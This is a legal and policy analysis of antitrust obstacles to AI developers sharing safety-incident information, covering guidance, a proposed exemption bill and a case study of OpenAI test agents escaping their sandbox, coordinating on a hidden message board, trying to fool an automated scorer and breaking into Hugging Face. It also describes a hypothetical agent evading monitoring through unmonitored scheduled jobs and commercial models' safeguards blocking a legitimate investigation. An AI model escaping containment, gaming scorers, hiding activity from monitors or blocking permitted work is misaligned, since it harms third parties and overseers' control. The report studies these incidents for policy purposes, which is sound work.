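The agencies don't appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, antitrust experts discussed guidance on AI safety as something the agencies might provide.

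An earlier statement, which the agencies issued in April 2014, shows what such guidance could look like. They announced that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", explaining that information about cyber threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to information about a jailbreak or an unmonitored scheduled job, but not to a schedule of upcoming models.

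### Legal routes open now

Alder and its rivals could describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, to exchange information on cyber threats and weaknesses. The department relied on the plan's ban on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. A similar ban would let Alder tell its rivals about its monitoring fault but probably not about its tests of an unreleased model.

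A letter describes what the department intends to do at the time, and it doesn't prevent customers or states from suing. Getting one can also take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. But Alder would need approval only for the channel, and could then use it for each new fault. The agencies can also choose to move faster. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about urgent COVID-19 projects within seven days.

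The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not three times as much. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, because the Act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information. The Act doesn't cover either agreements that restrict output or exchanges about prices or costs that the research doesn't reasonably require.

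Just Security considers the Act a poor fit for fast-moving work without a formal contract. That objection is a good one for a phone call between two engineers, but weaker for a standing channel such as the Forum's, which already has a written agreement. Even then, a court might not consider routine incident reports to be research.

**An independent intermediary.** Alder could send its report to an intermediary whose staff delete release plans, prices and customers' names before passing it on. The benefit comes from these deletions, since using an intermediary doesn't in itself make an exchange legal. The oil companies used a consultant, and that didn't protect them. The intermediary could also keep sales staff out of members' meetings and have an antitrust lawyer attend.

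An intermediary could aggregate its members' reports and publish only totals or averages. With six members, an average that weighted each company equally would have met the old numerical limits, because each would supply about 17% of it. An average weighted by spending might have failed, since one large company could account for more than 25%. Aggregation works for the cost of monitoring or the number of near misses, but not for a root-cause analysis, because it removes the details engineers need to fix the problem.

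The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, while it remains in force, also lets rivals share some safety information. It clearly covers cyber threat indicators, but lawyers disagree about what else it covers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research by AI developers, while Just Security maintains that it does not cover the new AI risks.

### The same exchange under EU law

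European developers, and American ones that sell in Europe, must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and less formal coordination that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Exchanging plans for prices or output can violate it even without proof that customers paid more, and a single exchange may be enough. Technical cooperation is usually safer, and an EU regulation exempts some joint research from the prohibition. But companies can't use technical cooperation to limit how good a safeguard will be. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because, together with Daimler, they had used technical meetings to avoid competing on how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation had been acceptable. By the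 same reasoning, Alder could explain its monitoring fault to a European rival, but the two could not agree to monitor no more than the law requires.

### Whether the fear is justified

Premise 2 holds that legal and commercial worries, including fear of antitrust law, keep developers silent. Just Security argues that antitrust is a central reason why they don't cooperate more on security. Researchers may need to act quickly, but lawyers need time to analyse each exchange, and the law is too unclear for them to let engineers just call their counterparts. The article reports that employees of some leading developers give this explanation off the record. It also quotes the Forum's director, Meserole, who told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

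Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that the fear has changed what companies do, because he runs the channel in question. But the companies he works for would benefit from stronger protection. The article was written by people who had drafted their own proposal and advised on a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would exempt work on some AI security risks. They accept that existing law presumably allows some ordinary sharing and, like Felstead, object mainly to the uncertainty.

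On the other side, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption too, and several thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation. They often added that guidance would help. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

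Officials have also questioned the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted whether they were sincere in seeking safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Another Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests a similar suspicion that the companies want to keep competitors out.

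Much of this argument concerns agreements to slow AI development, which carry far more legal risk than a report about a fault. Hovenkamp expects that a private agreement simply to restrain innovation would probably fail in court. A Lawfare article also identifies a coordinated pause as the kind of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. These are good reasons to worry about a joint pause, but they don't show that Alder would be at legal risk if it told three rivals to check their scheduled jobs.

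The first lawsuit fits this distinction because it targets an alleged agreement to slow development, not the exchange of safety information. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the agreement was illegal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself but object to the companies doing so together.

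The Sherman Act lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown pact still gives lawyers a reason for caution. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. If two members of a confidential channel later postponed their products in the same month, a plaintiff could cite their private contacts as signs of an agreement. Contact alone doesn't prove an agreement, but the companies might have to spend years and a great deal of money defending themselves. Good records of what they discussed would help.

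The history of cybersecurity suggests that rivals can share information despite the antitrust risk. Banks had exchanged warnings through their sharing centre for some 16 years before Congress gave them an antitrust exemption. Just Security points out that the agencies' 2014 statement left enough uncertainty for Congress to legislate the following year. But Congress also wanted to protect companies from other kinds of lawsuit, so the legislation doesn't show that the statement failed to encourage sharing.

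The case that existing law allows companies to share information is therefore stronger for jailbreaks, attackers' indicators and carefully edited accounts of past failures. A short statement like the one from 2014 would remove much of the legal uncertainty that remains, and a business review letter could do the same for a particular channel. Neither would help much if a company wanted to share its release plans. A top US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Developers could help by submitting a specific plan for sharing information about incidents.

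### Developers outside the group

A channel can also harm competition by excluding companies that need it. Just Security notes that none of the Forum's members are start-ups or smaller companies. If the six members learned about Alder's fault from each other, their agents would become safer while a start-up's agents went on deleting backups. The start-up's customers would suffer and might switch to the members.

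In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a closed information-sharing group's restrictions violated the Sherman Act. The Associated Press was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Its rules stopped members from supplying news to outsiders and let a member make it much harder for a local competitor to join. The Court did not require the cooperative to admit everyone, but members could no longer use the rules to keep out their own competitors.

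Excluding a competitor isn't always illegal. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, the Court held that an expulsion wasn't illegal per se unless the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. An excluded developer would have a weak claim against the Forum if it could learn about faults from published research. Its claim would be stronger if members had the only warning about a serious fault and withheld it to gain a competitive advantage.

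Technical standards can also exclude rivals, which is a risk for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Hovenkamp supports industry standards but describes one case of abuse, in which makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes within a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of the plastic's merits. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against them in 1988. A group of AI developers could similarly define an acceptable monitor so that only their own products qualified.

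A channel can lower this risk by admitting any developer that meets published conditions, such as keeping reports secure and contributing its own. Some conditions are justified because a careless member could leak an unpatched jailbreak to attackers. But Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive reports could exclude a start-up with few incidents to share. The channel could count reporting a near miss or helping to test a fix as a contribution. It could also send outsiders a short warning once members have fixed a fault, or sooner if the fault is already causing harm.

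## The proposed antitrust exemption for AI security risks

A bill introduced in July 2026 would exempt some cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. It would let them share information about certain serious risks and agree to slow down. Most of the opposition concerns the slowdowns.

Senators Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) and Jim Banks (R-Ind.) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-Calif.) introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9914, on the same day. Its cosponsors include Moran, Obernolte and Trahan, who sponsored the House bills on incident reporting (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

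### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only where AI has the potential to do one of six things, at any stage from development to use:

1. Fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea through theft or distillation, or serve one of them in some other way, so that it significantly threatens US national security.
2. Substantially help somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
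3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
4. Substantially reduce the ability of a developer, user, auditor or public authority to monitor, control or shut down the AI, including through deceptive or evasive behaviour.
5. Improve itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of anything above.
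6. Be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of anything above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Because the exemption covers potential risks, companies could discuss near misses and weaknesses that nobody has exploited. The fourth item, loss of oversight, is broad because it doesn't require any harm, while the items on foreign misuse and infrastructure require a significant threat to the country or the public.

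### Sharing information and agreeing to slow down

Under the sharing exemption, companies, researchers and other non-federal bodies could give each other information about a covered risk or assistance with it. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so Alder could lend a rival an engineer or send it a test for unmonitored scheduled jobs. Alder would not have to notify anyone. A start-up outside the Frontier Model Forum could also use the exemption.

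Under the slowdown exemption, companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. But they would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The department would have to keep the notice from the public. Alder and two rivals could send a notice on Monday and start holding back their new agents on Tuesday, and customers might never learn of the agreement.

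The slowdown exemption would change the law much more than the sharing exemption, because sharing a carefully edited report about a past fault is probably already legal, while agreeing to restrict output is often illegal.

### What a company would have to prove

The exemption applies only if companies share information, or agree to a slowdown, for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other purpose. Alder's account of its monitor would probably pass, but it might fail if half of the account discussed which customers wanted the next agent. Distillation is a harder case because a developer that helps rivals block it protects both national security and its own revenue, and the bill doesn't explain how a court should separate the two motives.

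A company that receives information must use it to deal with a covered risk and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. For example, a rival could restrict Alder's report to its security engineers and log who opens it. If the rival let its sales staff read the report, it could lose its own exemption.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a defendant company must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A plaintiff could therefore still sue and might obtain the company's internal messages about its motives before the company won. Careful records would help Alder defend itself against an antitrust claim, but the customer who lost the backups could ask for the same records.

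The sharing exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so Alder would have to leave its monitoring costs out of what it shares. The bill has no such list for agreements to slow down, perhaps because an agreement to hold back products is hard to distinguish from some of the conduct on the list. The companies would still have to prove their exclusive purpose, and a price agreement could hardly meet that test.

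The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law, and the exemption would not protect companies that failed to prove their purpose. A court could also stop companies that did prove it if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For instance, the government might argue that a joint pause would let a less careful foreign developer take the lead, or that sending an unpatched jailbreak to dozens of companies would help attackers. The companies would apparently not owe damages, because this exception to the exemption applies only to injunctions.

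### Two incident reports

Alder's report that its agents evaded monitoring fits the loss-of-oversight category well, because the agents behaved evasively and Alder could not see what their scheduled scripts did. A plaintiff might object that the gap affected only scheduled jobs and so didn't "substantially" reduce Alder's control. But an agent that can run any code in an unmonitored scheduled job has the potential to reduce control substantially.

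Suppose Alder also runs a public chatbot. Over several weeks the chatbot encourages a user with an eating disorder to stop eating, and the user is hospitalized. Alder finds that the chatbot's safeguards weaken in very long conversations, a fault that rivals' chatbots may share.

A report of this fault would probably fall outside the exemption. It involves no foreign government, weapon or critical infrastructure, and Alder can still read the conversations and switch the chatbot off. Alder could argue that a chatbot that ignores its safeguards has escaped its developer's control, but the bill lists "control" alongside monitoring, containing and disabling AI, which suggests that losing control means something more serious than harmful advice. The bill would cover a jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent but probably not one that produced dangerous diet advice.

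Alder could still share the chatbot report under ordinary antitrust law, and the risk would be low if the report left out prices and plans. But cautious lawyers might infer from the six categories that sharing anything else is dangerous. The bill has no clause stating that exchanges outside the exemption may still be lawful.

The bill creates exemptions only from antitrust law, so the customer could still sue over the backups and the chatbot's user over the hospital stay, and both could demand Alder's reports in discovery. The bill creates no privilege for the reports and doesn't stop regulators from using them against Alder. Its public-records exemption covers only slowdown notices.

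### From a June amendment to the defence bill

Latta's June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given the government more power over the companies. They would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department before a slowdown, and either agency could have removed the protection by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, the government has to persuade a court of this. The July bill also expressly protects the agreement to slow down, whereas the June draft protected exchanges of information to coordinate a slowdown.

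The July bill also moved foreign theft from fifth to first on the list of risks and added distillation to it. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, likewise presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage.

Senators also tried to add an exemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that they had since lost it. Congress still hadn't passed the bill on November 17, when former congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged it, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, to do so without adding provisions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry.

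The separate bill has made little visible progress. The House version was still with the Judiciary Committee in late August, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senate talks on broader AI safety legislation had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). No version of the exemption appears to have become law by early December.

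### The supporters' case

The sponsors' main example is distillation. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each developer sees only the attacks on its own models, so several would have to share their findings to see a whole campaign. A Washington think tank cited by Just Security thinks developers could usefully share details such as suspicious accounts, network addresses and coded versions of prompts.

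Supporters want a statute because guidance from the antitrust agencies would not bind customers who sue or states that enforce their own laws. The bill would protect companies from both kinds of case. It uses the 2015 cybersecurity Act's definition of antitrust law, and that definition includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law.

Just Security also defends the slowdown exemption. Suppose Alder limits a model with strong hacking skills to trusted customers while a rival sells an equally capable model to anyone. Foreign developers can then distil the rival's model, and Alder has given up sales for nothing. Developers might also want to give the government more time for pre-release testing than the 30 days a recent executive order requests, but fear falling behind rivals if they do so alone.

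The bill's endorsers include Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Google is the only leading AI developer on the list. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still stayed silent, that would be evidence against the antitrust part of premise 2, the claim that legal and commercial fears keep developers from sharing.

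### The argument over slowing down

Five days after the sponsors introduced the bill, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

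In June, Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works only if companies commit to it, check on each other and punish cheaters. Those same features would help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation but not a general exemption for AI companies. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

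*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Law360 reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging".

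Hanley and Rao called the companies' request a ruse in Washington Monthly. They also gave advice on how to structure AI safety talks in the meantime, so they evidently don't object to all contact between developers.

The antitrust experts who opposed an exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November exchange were also discussing slowdowns. The Chamber had asked them about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about an exemption limited to sharing information, although some of their reasons would apply to it:

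| Objection | Coordinated slowdowns | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies would use an exemption to protect their position (the administration) | Applies directly | Applies if members keep warnings from smaller rivals |
| The industry should not set its own pace (Karpf) | Applies directly | Hardly applies |
| Courts and agencies should not trade competition for safety (a Chamber expert) | Applies directly | Hardly applies, since sharing need not reduce competition |
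| Industries have used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards (a Chamber expert) | Applies | Applies if sharing leads to joint standards |
| Congress would write rules that technology soon overtakes (a Chamber expert) | Applies | Applies; the list of risks already omits most chatbot harm |
| Existing law can handle genuine cooperation (several Chamber experts) | Doubtful for a formal pause | Applies most strongly |

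The concern about standards is relevant to the bill because Google endorsed it as a way to collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". The sharing exemption doesn't mention standards. A shared benchmark for testing monitors might count as assistance, but a rule requiring every developer to use the same monitor could restrict competition. The companies might have to treat such a rule as an agreement to limit deployment and notify the Justice Department.

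Congress could remove most of these objections by passing the sharing exemption without the slowdown exemption and deciding separately whether the law should set the pace of AI development. Amodei himself moved in that direction in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If a law set those limits, developers would have less need to agree on them privately. The sharing exemption would still face the objection that existing law, perhaps with new guidance from the agencies, is good enough.

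## Whether the health-care design fits AI developers

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing an AI version of the 2005 health-care Act. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in test environments it had tried to seal off from the internet. Hundreds of its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face.

### Who knew what, and when

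OpenAI had a warning roughly eight weeks before it understood what its agents were doing. The dates behind this figure come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

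| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but those in charge did not know about the message board |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken in, without knowing whose model they ran on |
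| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents, and it connected them with the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents |

OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and accepts that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response. After the July outage, it repaired the damaged service and resumed testing, and the agents escaped again almost immediately.

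OpenAI then invited in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work by three researchers at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

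METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigation covered events up to July 13 and left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

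California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of refusing to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

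The state, which has yet to prove its allegations, wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation of its unfair-competition law. A company spokesperson said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

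### The same events with an AI version of a PSO

Suppose Congress had copied the 2005 Act for AI before these events, and OpenAI and its rivals had all joined an intermediary with the powers of a PSO. The most valuable report would have described what the team saw in late May, when there was still time to prevent the break-in. But OpenAI might never have sent it, because the information did not reach the company's own incident managers. Hospitals have the same problem when staff don't recognise an event as harm. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that fear of lawsuits held the information back, so a privilege would not have helped. A standard form and a named person to send it to might have.

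By late July OpenAI would have had a full incident to report. If California had then sued, these rules would have decided which documents it could obtain:

| Document | Open to the court? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' logs | Yes | They are original records |
| Messages in which the May team discussed what it saw | Yes | The team wrote them in the course of ordinary work |
| The security team's file on the July outage | Yes | OpenAI needed it to repair the service |
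| Any incident report that state law required | Yes | OpenAI would have written it to meet a legal duty |
| A root-cause analysis for the intermediary | No | OpenAI prepared it for the intermediary and sent it |
| METR's private report to OpenAI | Depends | Only a report that OpenAI commissioned for the intermediary would qualify |

California could still have compared OpenAI's public promises with the logs and questioned the company's staff under oath, but it would have lost OpenAI's own explanation of why its safeguards failed.

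Rivals would have received a warning without OpenAI's name on it, perhaps that agents in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet and contacted each other. The intermediary could have added the remedies that OpenAI later published, none of which depends on a trade secret:

- Monitor agents' reasoning during tests as well as in products. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
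- Pause the activity behind a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Train models to stop when a task is impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that OpenAI's models had never solved.

Anthropic did act on a warning from a rival, OpenAI, although the warning was public. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. This supports Flores's claim that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own logs.

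Anthropic's review is good evidence that rivals can use each other's safety information (premise 1) and will act on it (premise 4), but not that the sharing needs to be confidential. But a confidential channel might have supplied the details sooner. AI executives were demanding them by July 24, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI did not publish its technical report until August 26.

### Five members or 3,000

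Removing OpenAI's name would not have kept the company anonymous for long. A member that receives an anonymous report can rule itself out as the sender. In a channel with five members, that leaves four possible senders, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. With 3,000 members, a guess is right about 0.03% of the time.

A useful report also contains clues, such as the kind of test or the number of agents. Suppose each clue fits one in four of the members that didn't send the report, and that the clues are independent. With *n* members and *k* clues, the average number of possible senders is

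1 + (*n* − 2) / 4^*k*

The 1 represents the real sender, which fits every clue. The recipient knows it isn't the sender, so *n* − 2 other members could fit by chance.

| Clues in the report | Possible senders, 5 members | Possible senders, 3,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2,999 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 751 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 48 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4 |

A single clue nearly identifies the sender in the small channel. Five clues nearly do so even among 3,000 members, so a large membership protects a short report much better than a detailed one. The four recipients in the small channel can also identify the sender without any clues if they tell each other that they didn't send the report.

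A channel could admit more members, as the SAFE proposal would by including companies that use AI. This would help hide the source of a report about a customer's deleted backups, but it would do little to hide the source of a report about testing an unreleased frontier model, because only a handful of developers have one.

The alternative is to give up anonymity among members, as nuclear companies did when they let their chief executives hear each other's grades. AI developers could agree to restrict reports to safety staff and never mention them to customers. But a salesperson could break that agreement just by hinting that a rival has had trouble with its agents, and the rival would struggle to prove where the hint came from.

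### What else differs from a hospital

A detailed AI incident report can reveal what a company's next model can do, while a hospital reveals much less about its business when it explains how two vials got mixed up. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

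Some of the details would also have worried antitrust lawyers. OpenAI announced in August that its largest planned training run of one kind was on hold. An intermediary would have had to remove a plan like that from the report before passing it to rivals.

Serious AI incidents are also rare and varied, so developers have no equivalent of the Common Formats. In less than three weeks in July and August, public disclosures linked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to unauthorised activity during cybersecurity tests. EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in legal evidence, found that these were distinct failures. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake.

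The companies also described the causes differently. OpenAI called its models' behaviour misaligned, while Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure. A form that began with the outcome, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, would have grouped these incidents together, whereas one that began with the cause would have separated them and given each company a reason to choose the milder label.

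Even a few reports can reveal a pattern if the incidents involve the same supplier. Anthropic's incidents involved a misunderstanding about internet access with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Google later confirmed three more incidents in tests run by Irregular. An intermediary with all these reports could have spotted the connection, much as a PSO would notice that the same two vials were causing confusion at seven hospitals. Irregular was better placed than any one developer to spot it, so suppliers should be able to report as well. PBS reported that Irregular said the risks needed "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

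Some lessons will go out of date faster than others as AI models change. OpenAI has switched off the model that did most of the damage, so rivals would gain little from studying that model's quirks. The advice to monitor tests will be useful for longer. Anthropic needed only two days to search its records, so an intermediary should send a short alert within days and leave the full analysis for later.

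A hospital patient knows who treated her, but AI incidents also harm people and organisations that have no way of knowing whom to ask. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but learned whose they were only five days after announcing the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed Claude's intrusion. An AI law would therefore need a duty to tell victims promptly, regardless of any privilege.

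Developers can also learn from victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model that it could run itself. A channel that accepted reports only from developers would have missed this, just as most PSOs miss what patients and relatives notice.

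### When a company would report

A simple model shows which of these obstacles a privilege could remove. Suppose that Alder reports to its rivals through the channel if

*V* + *qF* > (1 − *s*)*L* + *A*

*L* is the legal cost Alder expects the report to add, and *s* is the share of that cost that a privilege removes. *A* is the business Alder expects to lose because its rivals know about the fault. *V* is the value of other members' reports, which Alder gets only if it contributes. If the law requires Alder to report to the channel, *F* is the penalty for staying silent and *q* is the chance that regulators find out. Without that requirement, *qF* is zero.

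The dollar amounts below are illustrative and in millions. They are based on a privilege that removes 80% of the legal cost and a $20 million penalty for silence. Regulators have a 40% chance of discovering Alder's silence, except in the last row, where the chance is 5%. The last three columns show Alder's net gain from reporting, and Alder reports only if that gain is positive.

| What Alder could report | *L* | *A* | *V* | No privilege or duty | Privilege only | Duty only |
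|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +9.5 |
| A fault that harmed a customer | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +6.0 |
| The same fault, while Alder is bidding against a rival | 3 | 4 | 2 | −5.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| A near miss visible only in Alder's logs | 1 | 4 | 2 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.0 |

Alder would share the jailbreak anyway, as the Frontier Model Forum's members already do. The privilege changes its decision only in the second row, where legal cost is the main obstacle. In the third row, Alder would still expect to lose the contract, so reporting would leave it 2 million worse off even with a perfect privilege. Only the duty makes it report in that case.

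Neither the duty nor the privilege works for the hidden near miss, and using both would still leave Alder 1.2 million short. The duty alone would work if audits raised the chance of discovery above 15%, and the duty and privilege together would work above 11%. Without audits, a duty therefore does least for the incidents that are easiest to hide.

In a small channel, the value of other members' reports also depends heavily on each member. Suppose four other members each contribute 0.5 million of the 2 million. With a privilege, Alder will report the fault that harmed its customer only if the others' reports are worth more than 1.6 million. If one of the four stops reporting, the value falls to 1.5 million and Alder stops too, which gives the rest less reason to continue. In a network of 3,000 hospitals, one member leaving would barely change the value of the reports.

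If non-contributors also received the reports, Alder would gain nothing extra by contributing, and the privilege would no longer be enough to persuade it to contribute. A channel that sends urgent warnings to outsiders should therefore share its detailed analysis only with contributors.

Nuclear companies cooperated partly because they feared that one company's disaster would hurt them all, and the model leaves out this fear. If helping to prevent a rival's disaster were worth 3 million to Alder, it would report the fault even during the bidding, as long as it also had a privilege.

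Companies may also weigh similar events differently. Anthropic published its three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Willison writes that Google knew about its own incidents in July but disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked, and that it said it hadn't thought they warranted public disclosure. Such judgments are a reason to define in advance which events a company must report.

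### What victims and the public would lose

A privilege would hide a company's most candid account of a failure from the people with the strongest claim to it. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If OpenAI had sent its analyses of the 80 or more incidents to an intermediary under a PSO-style law, it would have had a lawful reason to withhold them.

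Supporters of a privilege can reply that it protects analysis but leaves the facts open. That works reasonably well for a patient's chart, which a lawyer and a medical expert can read, but less well for the logs of thousands of agents. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though the agents were often unreliable. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study roughly a week of activity. Hugging Face or a small business would find it hard to repeat that work, even with a right to every file.

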